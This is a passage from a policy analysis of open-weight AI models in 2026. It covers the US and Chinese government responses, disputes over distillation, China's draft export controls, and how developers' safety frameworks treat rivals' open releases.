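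The episode shows that a defender can need a model that won't refuse. Attackers want the same thing, so the episode doesn't show which side gains more overall. It was also awkward for anyone hoping to ban Chinese models, because a Chinese model had helped an American company.

Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon make money when customers run models, no matter who made them, and many of the smaller signatories build products on models they could not afford to train. One of these was the coding company Replit, whose president, Michele Catasta, told Fortune (2026) that a ban would set an awful precedent.

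### Anthropic's and OpenAI's positions

Anthropic was the only frontier developer that declined to sign, as Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) noted. On 27 July its chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied on the company's website that "Anthropic has never advocated for a ban on open-weights models", and he called models without dangerous capabilities "a public good".

Amodei's greatest fear was that an authoritarian government would build more powerful AI than the United States and use it for military dominance or repression. He argued that this danger did not depend on whether the weights were public, since the most dangerous model might be trained in secret and handed to the Chinese army. His second fear was misuse of open weights. Attackers could use a strong open model for hacking or biological weapons, and no one could monitor them or withdraw the model. But a ban on American businesses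 using such models would not stop criminals.

He also asked for tighter controls on chips for China, action against "industrial-scale distillation", and compulsory safety tests for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed. He wanted the tests to be global and thought China might agree to them, at least for biological weapons. He disputed the letter's claim that broad access helps defenders more than attackers. In biology he expected the reverse, because someone might turn a virus into a weapon quickly, while developing and distributing a vaccine takes years.

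Amodei gave up a possible commercial advantage for Anthropic by rejecting a ban, so self-interest does not explain everything he wrote. His other proposals would still help the company. Chip controls would slow its Chinese competitors, and a crackdown on distillation would protect its product. Even a neutral safety test would be harder for open models to pass. A hosted model can pass with filters and monitoring in place, but it is fair to test an open model without them because an attacker would run it that way. The stricter test reflects a real difference in risk, and it would also leave Anthropic with fewer free competitors.

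OpenAI's position is less clear. On 22 July, two days before the letter, a spokesperson told Axios that progress in Chinese open-weight models was "not an argument against openness" but showed the need for a national framework to test new models quickly. OpenAI's blueprint, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, had proposed making CAISI the main federal body for frontier AI safety. The company warned against distillation, as Anthropic did, and then signed the letter that defended it as a legitimate technique. Palazzolo and Efrati reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic Are Quietly Teaming Up in Washington* that the two companies were lobbying to extend government reviews to competitors such as Meta and SpaceXAI, and raising alarms about Chinese open models.

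Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026) described Altman as trying to take both sides. OpenAI earned its money from closed models, but it also had reasons to support open weights. It had published gpt-oss, wanted developers' goodwill, and had just experienced a government delay that open-weight developers did not face. Signing the letter required little of OpenAI, since it committed no one to release anything.

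### The August framework and its exemption for open models

On 4 August, officials showed AI companies the voluntary testing framework that Trump had ordered in June. Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026), in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*, cited three unnamed people who said the framework would not apply to open-weight models. Their account does not limit the exemption to American models. The news aggregator AskFuzz instead ran a headline that described the United States as sparing Chinese models from testing.

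The reporters linked the choice to the administration's desire to concentrate on the most capable American products, which open models did not yet match, and to avoid rules so heavy that the country would lose its lead over China. National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross said at a conference in Las Vegas that open models had a "tremendous role" and that the administration wanted to support American ones, AskFuzz reported. This was consistent with the 2025 AI Action Plan, which let developers decide whether to publish weights.

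There was also a practical argument for the exemption. The review was voluntary, and Moonshot had little reason to hand an unreleased model to the NSA. Including open models would in practice have meant reviewing American ones and delaying their release while K3 was available to everyone. Reviews of closed models would also give some warning of what open models could do a few months later.

The objection to the exemption is that it covers the models for which review before release matters most. Anthropic could switch off its closed models within hours in June, but no developer can do that with published weights. AISI's findings strengthen the objection, since it measured a narrowing gap and found that safeguards barely worked. Tests of closed models can't fully replace a review of open ones, because they don't show how a particular open model behaves after fine-tuning.

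Exempting models by type of release also gives companies an incentive to publish their weights. If an American company plans to sell access to a model that crosses the NSA's threshold, officials may press it to wait, as they pressed OpenAI, but it can avoid the framework altogether by publishing the weights. Few companies would give away their best model to avoid a 30-day review. Even so, the rule would treat publishing weights more leniently than selling access, though publishing is harder to reverse. The order did not require this exemption, because it defined covered models by their hacking ability.

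The administration may also have had doubts. On 5 August The Daily Signal reported that officials were considering extending the framework to open models after all. Both this report and the earlier one about the exemption relied on unnamed sources, and the government had published no text to check them against. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI*, found that by 13 October the framework was still not public and it was unclear which models it covered. This secrecy is a particular problem for developers of open models, because they cannot undo a release if they have misjudged what the government expects.

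### The dispute over distillation

Officials were more willing to act against distillation than against open weights themselves. In July the White House accused China of "large scale" theft from American companies to build its open models, TechRadar reported, and US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer called Chinese distillation a form of intellectual property theft. SecureWorld's *The AI Industry Just Picked a Side* described the controversy over K3 as unresolved.

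The most specific figures concern a different company, Alibaba. According to Gupta, a technology blogger, Anthropic told the Senate Banking Committee in June that Alibaba's Qwen laboratory had held 28.8 million exchanges with Claude over 44 days, through about 25,000 fraudulent accounts. That averages 26 exchanges per account per day, about what a busy programmer might generate, so such a campaign would be hard to spot by checking accounts one at a time.

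On 8 September, three American security agencies issued an advisory formally accusing six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation, The Next Web reported that month. Distillation is common and not in itself illegal, though it can breach OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms. In talks in July, Chinese officials had reportedly defended it as a standard technique.

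People who agree that distillation happened still disagree about how much it helped Chinese models narrow the gap with American ones. In a Reuters story of November 2026, *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, an unnamed American official said Washington saw distillation as the main reason, while two people familiar with Chinese developers said it was one factor among several. Amodei's view is closer to the official's. He argued that distillation takes far less computing than training from scratch, and so partly makes up for China's shortage of chips, but that it can only bring Chinese models to within a few months of the American frontier.

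The lag of four to seven months reported by AISI is consistent with distillation, because a copy has to come out after the original, but a capable developer with fewer chips would also be late. K3's wins over Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on some tests do not rule out distillation, because a company can train on another model's answers and then improve the result by reinforcement learning.

DeepSeek's work on R1 had already shown that distillation and reinforcement learning can each produce large gains. Moonshot credits K3's progress to a new design and better training methods, which it says turn computing power into capability about 2.5 times as efficiently as K2's did. Moonshot could have made these improvements and also distilled Claude. Only Moonshot's training data or the American companies' account logs could show how much each contributed.

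The effect of a crackdown depends on how much distillation has narrowed the gap with American models. If it is the main cause, blocking it should widen the gap again and leave American developers facing weaker free competitors. If it is a minor cause, sanctions would mostly punish companies that could have built nearly the same models anyway. Supporters of open models also warned that treating distillation as theft could restrict independently trained models. American companies have a stake in what counts as theft too, since Meta had reportedly trained on its rivals' outputs.

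## Chinese developers' open releases and Beijing's draft export controls

In July 2026, while officials in Washington argued about restricting Chinese open models, officials in Beijing were discussing their own restrictions with the models' developers. This was a sharp change because most leading Chinese developers had published weights since R1, with the government's encouragement.

### Open releases after R1

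Baidu, which runs China's largest search engine, changed its position most clearly. Its chief executive, Robin Li, had argued for closed models throughout 2024, predicting that open ones would fall further behind. In July he called open source an "IQ tax", Chinese slang for money wasted through gullibility. On 14 February 2025, less than four weeks after R1 came out, Baidu announced that it would publish the weights of its next model family. A few days later, Li told investors that Baidu had learned from DeepSeek that publishing its best models could greatly help adoption.

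| Company | Before R1 | Open releases after R1 |
|---|---|---|
| Baidu | Kept its main models closed | ERNIE 4.5, up to 424 billion weights (June 2025) |
| Moonshot AI | Kept its Kimi models closed | Kimi K2 (July 2025) and K3 (July 2026) |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) | Published small models, kept its best closed | GLM-4.5 (July 2025), GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 (2026) |
| ByteDance | Kept its main models closed | Seed-OSS, 36 billion weights (August 2025) |
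| MiniMax | Published MiniMax-01 days before R1 | MiniMax-M1 (June 2025) and later models |
| Tencent | Published Hunyuan-Large in November 2024 | Hunyuan-A13B (June 2025) |
| Alibaba | Published most of its Qwen models | Qwen3 (April 2025) and many others |

The last three companies would probably have kept publishing weights without R1. Baidu, Moonshot and Z.ai changed more, because they began to publish their best models or ones close to them. Attitudes also changed quickly. On 24 February 2025, Haixia Dushi Bao ran a Xinhua report from a developers' conference in Shanghai, *国产大模型加速 开源渐成“必选项”* (2025), whose headline described open source as becoming a must for Chinese models.

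### Why Chinese companies published weights

Publishing weights helped Chinese companies find users abroad, where few people had heard of them. Justin Wong, an engineer at Moonshot, wrote after the release of K2 that the first reason for opening it was to make a name for the company. He added that outside developers had adapted the model for other hardware within a day, and that a company could not hide a weak model behind clever product engineering once anyone could run it.

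Open weights also helped Chinese developers cope with a shortage of chips. American export controls limited what they could buy, and in February 2025 DeepSeek temporarily had to stop taking new payments for its hosted service because it lacked servers. If a company publishes its weights, American and European hosts can serve the foreign customers it cannot serve itself, including those who would not trust a service in China with their data.

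DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, gave another reason for open releases in 2024, telling the Chinese news outlet 36Kr that publishing research and models helped attract talented people. Officials encouraged open releases after R1. President Xi Jinping included Liang in a televised meeting with business leaders in February 2025, and in August the State Council, China's cabinet, called for a thriving open-source ecosystem in its "AI Plus" policy.

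None of these reasons requires a company to keep publishing its best model, and some companies have stopped or never started. Alibaba kept Qwen3-Max, which had over a trillion weights, closed in September 2025. Baidu did the same with ERNIE 5.0 two months later. ByteDance has published smaller models but not the ones behind Doubao, its popular chatbot. The companies made these decisions for commercial reasons, well before the government proposed any controls. A company that is well known and has enough chips gains less from giving its model away, although it can still earn money from an open one. TechRepublic's *China Considers Export Controls on AI Models, Training Data and Chip Technology* (July 2026) linked to a report that demand for Kimi K3 had pushed Moonshot's annual recurring revenue to $300 million.

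### The talks of July 2026

Reuters reported in July that Chinese authorities had discussed with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai restricting foreign access to the country's most advanced models, including unreleased ones. The Financial Times then reported, according to TechRepublic, that the Ministry of Commerce was asking companies about possible limits on sending training data abroad and on foreigners' downloads of the weights of the most advanced models. Foreign customers would still have been able to use those models online. The ministry also asked whether to stop foreign manufacturers such as TSMC from making advanced chips to Chinese companies' designs, and whether to tighten control of foreign takeovers.

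Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China's AI Export Controls* dates the closed-door talks to June and describes tiered options, ranging from only requiring developers of basic tools to register to keeping the most capable future models in China. A group of legal scholars had also made an unofficial proposal, and it is unclear whether the tiers came from them or from officials.

Companies reportedly warned the ministry that tighter controls could slow innovation and make it harder for their models to win users abroad. The text the government published in October was milder than the ideas reported in July on two points. It included quick licensing routes for publishing weights and for having chips made abroad. The ministry said it had consulted the main companies before drafting, so the warnings may have had some effect.

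### What the October draft covers

On 16 October China's Ministry of Commerce (2026) and the Ministry of Science and Technology proposed adding 40 technologies to the national catalogue of prohibited and restricted exports. AI accounts for 23 of them, solar power for 12 and biomedicine for five. Companies may not export a prohibited technology and need a licence to export a restricted one. Of the 40 additions, 14 would be prohibited and 26 restricted.

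The ministries would ban the export of technology for using AI to generate and alter malicious code, and of large models trained on China's "core data" and then offered as a service. Core data is the most sensitive class under China's Data Security Law and covers matters such as national security and the foundations of the economy. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) lists another banned group, AI agents that serve critical information infrastructure, national defence and core government work.

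For developers of open models, the restricted list matters more. Token Runner's *Beijing's Turn* (2026), which quotes the draft's annex item by item, gives three tests for a restricted model. Meeting any one of them is enough:

- training took at least 10^26 operations
- the model has at least 2 trillion weights
- it ranks in the world's top ten on mainstream public evaluations at the time of export

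The first figure is the one the Biden administration used in its AI Diffusion Rule, and few Chinese models are likely to reach it soon. Kimi K3 uses about 104 billion weights per token. At six operations per active weight per token, Moonshot would have needed roughly 160 trillion training tokens to reach the figure, while DeepSeek used about one-eleventh as many for V3. This estimate leaves out reinforcement learning. But K3 has 2.8 trillion total weights, so it easily exceeds the size threshold.

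The ranking test could apply to much smaller models. R1 was far below the other two thresholds, but it tied for first place in one of Chatbot Arena's rankings within days of its release. Under these rules, DeepSeek would have needed a licence to publish R1 if officials had accepted Arena as a mainstream evaluation. A model's rank also depends on what other developers release, so a Chinese model can drop out of the top ten because American companies publish better ones. It would then no longer need a licence unless its size or training computation exceeded one of the other thresholds.

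Other restricted items include AI-assisted discovery of software vulnerabilities, the design of AI chips at 14 nanometres or below, and technology for clusters of more than 10,000 AI chips. The list also includes advanced agent systems, defined by thresholds such as at least 60 agents working at once and at least 200 tools.

### Hosted access and unpublished weights

CCTV News' *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026) printed in full the written answers in which the ministry's spokesperson explained how the rules would apply to models. The rules would apply when a restricted technology moves from China to another country. Someone in Brazil who sends a question to a model through an app receives only an answer, so no model technology is exported.

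| What the Chinese company does | Treatment in the draft |
|---|---|
| Leaves weights online that it has already published | Outside the controls |
| Offers a restricted model through an app, website or programming interface | Outside the controls |
| Puts a lightweight version on a user's device | Outside the controls |
| Publishes the weights of a new restricted model | Needs a licence, but can get one automatically |
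| Runs a restricted model on its own cloud abroad | Needs a licence, but may get one automatically |
| Installs a restricted model on other systems abroad | Needs a licence |
| Exports a prohibited technology | Banned |

The exemption for public technology protects people who already use Chinese open models. It covers anything that has entered the public domain through open-source release or academic papers, so R1 and Kimi K3 are outside the controls whatever their size. For models still on a company's servers, which are not exempt, the ministry promised automatic licensing that would let companies in effect "report and export at once". Caixin's *中国限制或禁止出口AI、生物医药和光伏三领域共40项技术* (2026) describes the draft the same way, with past open models exempt and future ones eligible for automatic licences.

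Automatic licensing would save a lot of time, since China's technology-export regulations give officials up to 30 working days to review an ordinary application and another 15 once the exporter has a signed contract. But a company would still need the government's permission to publish a restricted model, which export law has not required before. The government would also learn about each major release beforehand, and it could later slow or refuse approvals without a new law. Licences exist only for restricted technologies, so a company presumably could not use this route to publish a prohibited model.

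Under the draft controls, as under the AI Diffusion Rule, developers could supply a model to the whole world more easily than to a single customer. A Chinese developer would need an ordinary licence to give a foreign bank a private copy of a restricted, unpublished model for the bank's own servers, but could expect almost immediate approval to publish the weights. On paper, at least, this gives Chinese companies a small reason to prefer open release.

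### Registration and the end of the consultation

One part of the announcement took effect immediately, and since 16 October companies have had to register before exporting any of the listed technologies. Registration is not a licence, and companies judge for themselves whether they need to register. The requirement covers transfers of ownership, licences to use Chinese technology abroad, and sales of companies that own the technology to foreign buyers. On the form, companies must give the recipient, destination, intended use and expected price, details that suit a contract between two companies better than a free download.

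Companies have made open releases under the Ministry of Commerce's technology export registration procedures. MiniMax told the Hong Kong stock exchange on 23 October that it had registered several models for open release and licensing abroad, including some it had not yet launched, according to Yicai's *MINIMAX：完成若干近期已发布及预期将发布的模型的开源及海外授权使用所需的商务部技术出口登记手续* (2026). A day earlier, a social media account run by China's state broadcaster reported that both DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and gone ahead with open releases and overseas licensing, according to ITHome's *DeepSeek、MiniMax 已顺利履行登记手续，完成开源和海外授权使用* (2026).

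Gradient Flow had suggested in the summer that the first real signal would be how Chinese laboratories released their next models. The signal in October was reassuring, but it is not very strong evidence. State media had a strong incentive to publicise a smooth start, and registration is much less demanding than the licensing that would replace it.

The consultation closed on 15 November. By early December the ministries did not appear to have published either a final catalogue or an amended draft, so the registration duty remains in force and the licence requirements have not taken effect. Three weeks is too short a delay to mean much, since the ministries took almost a year to finalise the changes they proposed in December 2022 and about six months for those of January 2025.

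### GLM-5.3 and the hacking provisions

Z.ai launched GLM-5.3 on 14 August and released the weights two weeks later, after the July talks and about seven weeks before the ministries published the October draft. The headline of EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026) suggests the weights came out alongside the draft, but the article cites NIST for the August dates.

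GLM-5.3 is a hard case for the proposed rules because it is good at hacking. CAISI found that it was stronger in this area than any other open-weight model the center had evaluated, and about four months behind the American frontier. Z.ai said that late in training, these abilities had advanced faster than it expected. Anthropic compared GLM-5.3 with its own April model, Mythos Preview. On ExploitBench, GLM-5.3 completed a working attack in 50 of 410 attempts, and Mythos Preview in 56. On a separate set of 100 tasks, GLM-5.3 took full control of a program's execution in 4% of trials, compared with 6% for Mythos Preview.

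Anthropic wants stricter testing of open models, so it had an interest in showing how dangerous one could be. It also ran both tests in sealed environments without defenders. Still, the results fit the UK AI Security Institute's estimate of a four- to seven-month lag, since GLM-5.3 came close to Mythos Preview on these tests less than five months after Mythos Preview appeared.

Z.ai took part in the ministry's talks, so it knew officials were considering limits when it released the weights. Its decision to go ahead suggests that Beijing either had not firmly decided to stop such a release or had no ready way to do so. Z.ai may also have hurried to publish before new rules arrived, though there is no public evidence of this. The two-week wait for the weights is weak evidence of caution, since Moonshot had planned a similar gap for K3.

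The October draft would not affect GLM-5.3, because its weights are already public. The effect on a successor would depend on whether the ban covers general models, which the ministry's answers leave open. The prohibited list covers AI technology for generating malicious code, and the restricted list covers AI-assisted discovery of vulnerabilities. A general model that can write a working attack arguably does both. If officials applied the ban to general models, Z.ai could not lawfully publish a stronger GLM at all. If they applied it only to specialised tools, the hacking provisions would hardly affect open weights, though a better GLM might still need a licence because of its size or ranking.

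### Retreat, security filter or bargaining

On the day the draft came out, Saillofest (2026) asked in *Pékin prépare un contrôle inédit sur l'exportation de ses modèles d'IA* whether it meant the end of large Chinese open models. The worry has some basis, since the tests for restricted models single out the strongest ones, officials had talked in July about limiting downloads, and Alibaba and Baidu had already closed some of their best models for their own reasons. But the government also promised to approve open releases almost at once, which it would be unlikely to do if it had decided to end them.

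Chinese officials and the experts quoted in state media describe the revision as a narrow security measure. The spokesperson called it routine and said that the vast majority of AI technologies would remain freely exportable. Ren Qing, a lawyer at Global Law Office in Beijing, said in China Daily's *Draft revision aims to better streamline tech exports* (2026) that the additions were limited to core, foundational and advanced technologies in the three fields. The bans on malicious code and on models trained with core data support this reading, as does the worry in Beijing about models like Mythos, described in *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), a Reuters story carried by AsiaOne.

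But security does not explain the whole list. Size alone does not make a model with 2 trillion weights dangerous, and a top-ten ranking may reflect skill at writing or mathematics. Cui Fan, a trade professor in Beijing, gave Global Times a more commercial reason, saying that updating the catalogue helps keep other countries from "cherry-picking" China's most advanced technologies. This commercial motive best explains the solar items, since Chinese companies lead the industry and want to stay ahead.

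The third reading is that Beijing wants something to bargain with. It has used this catalogue that way before. In August 2020, two weeks after President Trump ordered ByteDance to sell TikTok's American business, the ministries added recommendation algorithms to the list, which gave Beijing a say over any sale. The 2026 draft came five weeks after American agencies accused six Chinese companies of industrial-scale distillation, while American controls still kept the best AI chips out of China. The two governments had also set up a dialogue on advanced AI in September, which gave them a place to negotiate.

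That evidence is circumstantial. The spokesperson denied that the revision was aimed at any country, and Beijing has not publicly offered to drop it in return for anything. Token Runner found no official American reaction by 28 October. The ministry promised easier exports to fellow members of the World AI Cooperation Organization, a body that China promotes. This could help Beijing gain support among poorer countries, but only through private transfers of technology, because anyone can download published weights.

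The most convincing account combines parts of all three. In The Straits Times' *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* (2026), the columnist Catherine Thorbecke argued that Beijing was making clear that it could cut off open models, but was not yet doing so. That fits the draft, under which the strongest new models would need permission and nearly all of them are supposed to get it. For now, a company such as Moonshot would face a little more paperwork before its next release. Its foreign users would face new uncertainty, because officials could start refusing licences at any time for reasons unrelated to the model.

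## Whether a rival's release leads others to release too

If Beijing began refusing licences under its draft catalogue, the case for publishing a model would change for American companies too, because it depends partly on which models people can already download.

### Gains, lost revenue and added harm

A simple sum shows how a rival's release can push a company either way. Suppose a company values the release of a model's weights at

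V = G − R − H

G is the gain in users and influence. R is the revenue the company loses when people run the model without paying for it. H is the additional harm the release makes possible, to the extent that the company takes harm into account. The company publishes if V is positive and holds back if it is negative. The scores below are illustrative, since nobody has measured all three quantities on one scale.

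| Situation | Gain (G) | Lost revenue (R) | Added harm (H) | V | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rival release | 4 | 3 | 3 | −2 | Hold |
| A rival has just published a comparable model | 3 | 1 | 1 | +1 | Release |
| The rival has already won the users | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 | Hold |

A developer that released its model's weights when no comparable open model existed would attract many users. But its paying customers could switch to free copies, and attackers would get a better model than any they already had.

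When a rival releases a comparable model, a company has less to lose by releasing its own. Customers who want a free model can switch to the rival's whatever the company does, so it has less revenue to protect. Attackers can already download a similar model, so releasing another adds less risk. The company gains slightly less from releasing because it now has competition, but most developers have not yet chosen a model, so V becomes positive.

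If the company waits to release its model until developers have built their tools and products on the rival's, releasing still costs little, but the company misses most of the gain.

A rival's release lowers the total costs of publishing by 4 points, whether the rival's model is new or established. It lowers the gain by 1 point if the model is new and by 3 if it is established. The case for publishing gets stronger whenever the costs fall by more than the gain. This happens even when the rival has won the users, since V rises from −2 to −1. But because V starts at −2, the company changes its decision only if the costs fall by over 2 points more than the gain does.

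Now suppose a company sells little access to its models and would have published without a rival's release, with a sum of 4 − 1 − 2 = +1. If a rival's release wins most of the users, the sum might become 1 − 1 − 1 = −1, which gives the company a reason to hold back. The gain has fallen by 3 points and the costs by only 1, because the company never had much revenue at stake.

The same Chinese releases could therefore push OpenAI towards open weights and Meta away from them. The two companies did move in opposite directions in the summer of 2025, when OpenAI published gpt-oss six days after Mark Zuckerberg said Meta would be careful about what it opened. But the failure of Llama 4 and Meta's rising spending could explain Meta's retreat even without Chinese competition.

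### How well the sum fits the record

The first prediction is that a company will publish weights after a rival releases a comparable open model. OpenAI did so in 2025, and so did Meta in October 2026, after Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 had come out. The clearest counterexample is the first Muse Spark, which Meta kept closed in April 2026. SemiAnalysis judged that it lagged two open models released at around the same time, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K2.6, on most benchmarks. Meta gave a safety reason for keeping it closed, and was also preparing to sell access. Anthropic is a simpler exception, since no rival's release has led it to publish any weights.

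The prediction that a company will hold back once a rival has won the users has less support. Lambert observed that Western open models get "astonishingly more adoption" than Chinese ones of the same size and performance, even though the Chinese models usually come out first. If he is right, an American company can release late and still attract plenty of users, so its gain from releasing would fall only slowly. A comparable Chinese release would then be more likely to prompt an American one than the third row of the table suggests.

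Because its three numbers are unmeasured, the sum can be made to fit almost any decision after the fact. It also leaves out motives that have little to do with rivals' open models. For example, Chan (2026), in *Zuckerberg manifesto pushes an open-source approach on AI*, reported for the Associated Press that Zuckerberg fears a few people, companies or governments could control superintelligence. That fear is a reason to publish when rivals' models are closed, and if anything it is a weaker reason when good open models are already available.

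### Why releases should stop near rivals' level

The sum is more useful for predicting how good a model a company will publish. A rival's release lowers R and H only for models up to the rival's level. If a company's model is much better than anything people can download, neither its customers nor attackers can get the extra ability elsewhere for free, so R and H are closer to their original values. A company loses little by releasing a model much worse than the rival's, but few people want such a model. The most attractive choice is therefore a model at about the rival's level or slightly above it, which can win users while keeping R and H low.

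American companies that sell access have mostly behaved like this. OpenAI's gpt-oss was about as good as the leading Chinese open models, and OpenAI kept GPT-5 closed. Meta's Muse Spark Open was behind Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, and Meta kept its stronger Muse Wonder models to itself. *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) reports that when Meta launched Muse Spark 1.3 in September 2026, it would not say whether it would open the weights. None of these companies appears to have published a large model well ahead of the open competition since R1.

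Chinese companies have released leading open models without waiting for a rival to do so. R1 and Kimi K3 were each well ahead of other open models when they came out. Moonshot, little known abroad and short of chips, had more to gain than OpenAI and less to lose. A company with scores like 5 − 1 − 2 = +2 will publish whether or not others do. The first row of the table therefore describes only some developers, and the sum explains companies that follow a release better than those that release first. A race to release open weights needs at least one company with unusual incentives to start it.

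### How small steps add up

Publishing slightly above the rivals' level can look harmless each time and still lead somewhere dangerous. Suppose the best open model scores 50 on a test of dangerous abilities, and experts think that 60 is where serious danger begins. Developers accept that a release may exceed the best open model by 2 points, because so small a step adds little marginal risk. If every developer uses the full allowance, the best open model after n releases scores

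50 + 2n

The fifth release reaches 60 and the sixth passes it, scoring 62. The sixth developer can truthfully report that its model is only 2 points more dangerous than one people can already download. But together the releases have raised the level by 12 points, without any single developer taking a large step. Nobody can withdraw the earlier weights, so the level can only go up.

Letting developers match the best open model but not exceed it would keep each release from raising the limit for the next if tests were perfectly accurate, but they are not. A developer whose tests underestimate its own model by 2 points could release a model 2 points above the best open one without knowing it. Developers with a commercial reason to publish have little incentive to look for such errors.

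The alternative is a fixed limit, under which developers publish no model above 60, whatever rivals have done. This works until someone breaks the limit. Developers who still respect it then have to withhold models that would add almost no danger, and they lose users to the one who broke it, so a purely fixed limit becomes hard to keep. A purely marginal test, however, is too permissive before anyone has crossed the limit.

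OpenAI's altered gpt-oss scored about one or two such steps above R1-0528 on external biology tests, but by the time of release, newer Chinese models had caught up with it on most of OpenAI's own tests. In *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel of the Centre for Future Generations in Brussels objected that such comparisons rest on "a moving target" and that no outsider oversaw OpenAI's release decision.

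They also pointed out that within weeks DeepSeek and Alibaba released open models of similar capability without presenting comparable evaluations. This suggests that the ratchet has worked differently in practice. Chinese companies have raised the capability of the best open models for commercial reasons, often by more than a small step, and have published little about marginal risk. American companies have then argued that their own models add little risk beyond that of the open models already available. Their models have stayed near or below the capability of the best open model, so they have done little to raise it further.

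### OpenAI's clause on rivals

OpenAI's rules for dangerous capabilities, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), cover the effect of rivals' releases. The "Marginal risk" section addresses the possibility that another frontier developer will release a system with High or Critical capability, the framework's two danger levels, without comparable safeguards. Such a release could raise the risk to the world and limit how much OpenAI's own safeguards could reduce it.

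If OpenAI can rigorously confirm that this has happened, it may lower the safeguards it requires in that area, but only on three conditions:

- It judges that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, which it defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.
- It publicly acknowledges the change.
- It keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and shares information to support that claim.

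Fortune (2025) interpreted the new policy as allowing OpenAI to release even a model with "critical risk" if a rival had already released a similar one. It cited Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with extinction risks, among the critics. Fortune's reading is possible because the clause covers Critical systems. But the first condition concerns the overall risk, which a second Critical system in wide use would often increase.

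The third condition matters most for open weights. When a rival publishes the weights of a dangerous model, users can remove its safeguards. They could do the same to an equally dangerous model published by OpenAI, so it is hard to see how OpenAI's safeguards would be "more protective". OpenAI would need safeguards that survive fine-tuning, which nobody has reliably built. Read strictly, the clause could let OpenAI loosen the filters on a hosted model after a rival's open release, but would not let it publish a comparable model.

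The condition also prevents two companies that both adopt the clause from repeatedly undercutting each other's protections, because each has to stay more protective than the other. But if a third company has made no such promise, both can still lower their protections to just above its level.

Rivals can also affect OpenAI's decisions less conspicuously. When OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group decides whether a model's safeguards are good enough, it considers, among other things, "the baseline risk from other deployments". OpenAI did not attach the three conditions to this step, so the group could give some weight to a rival's open release without OpenAI publicly announcing that it was relaxing anything.

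But a rival's release cannot easily change whether a model counts as dangerous in biology. The framework compares a model's help to novices with the tools available in 2021, before ChatGPT existed, so Kimi K3 and its successors are not part of the baseline, however strong they are. This is close to the fixed line in the ratchet example. The hacking threshold is less fixed because it refers to removing "existing bottlenecks" to cyberattacks without giving a date. Someone could therefore argue that a new model doesn't remove any bottlenecks if an open model has already removed them.

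The 2025 clause still appears to be in force. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a separate *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet Californian and EU law, and said that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks. The new framework keeps the 2021 baseline for biology, and its section on accepting risk makes no allowance for rivals' releases.

In August, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was preparing a new version of its Preparedness Framework because its Astra model was nearing the Critical level in hacking. On 1 September, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that Astra was its first model to reach that level, but the announcement still linked to the framework's April 2025 update. By early December, OpenAI did not appear to have published the new version or used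 the clause.

A company that publishes a model's weights also gives up the ability to require monitoring. Constantin reported that the new monitoring for Astra has a computing overhead of about 20%. OpenAI can require it on a service it runs, but people who download a model have no reason to accept the extra computing.

### Meta's "uniquely enable" test

Meta's first framework, published in February 2025, gave rivals' releases even more weight. It based risk levels on whether a model would "uniquely enable" one of a set of attack scenarios, such as breaking into a well-protected company network without human help (Meta, 2025). If people could carry out the same attack with a rival's open model, Meta's model would not uniquely enable it.

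A second rule had a similar effect. Meta considered only "net new" outcomes, meaning catastrophes that people could not already bring about at that scale or cost "with existing tools and resources". A rival's published model is an existing tool, so a strong enough Chinese release could have put a danger outside the framework's scope even though the danger to the public had grown.

Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, which replaced the first version in April 2026, changed both rules:

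| | February 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Critical risk | The model would uniquely enable an attack scenario and Meta cannot mitigate the risk | The same, or continued development could substantially contribute to a scenario |
| High risk | The model gives significant uplift but does not enable a full scenario | Deployment could substantially contribute to a scenario |
| What Meta does at High risk | Does not release until it has reduced the risk to moderate | Deploys only with tested safeguards that reduce the risk to moderate or lower |
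| Baseline for a "net new" outcome | Existing tools and resources | Existing tools and resources, without general-purpose AI |

Under the 2026 version, Meta mainly considers how much a model contributes to an attack, whether or not another model could contribute as much. Meta also took general-purpose AI out of the baseline, as OpenAI had largely done a year earlier. It still tests a group of comparable models and reports their results for context, and its reviewers may well be less concerned about a model whose results are similar.

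It is unclear how Muse Spark Open qualified for release under the stricter rules. Before Meta added safeguards, the first Muse Spark crossed the High threshold for chemical and biological risks. The April framework requires Meta to test an open model's safeguards against attackers who can retrain it, so ordinary refusals would not reduce the risk enough. Six months later, Meta published a later version of the same model, reporting "strong safeguards across risk categories measured" and saying that the model met its thresholds for release.

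There are three possible explanations. The safeguards may have survived attempts to remove them, Meta may have concluded from better tests that the underlying danger was lower, or the thresholds may have changed. The last is possible because the October announcement cites a newer document, the Meta Superintelligence Scaling Framework. The full evaluation report that Meta promised should help show which explanation is right. If Meta's assessment relied on Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 already being public, then Meta kept the reasoning behind "uniquely enable" but dropped most of the wording.

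### Leads and safety

The sum treats each release separately, but releases also change how companies compete. The philosopher Nick Bostrom examined this in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), before open-weight language models existed. He expected more openness to be mostly beneficial in the short term because more people could use existing inventions. He worried more about the period when developers are close to building very advanced AI.

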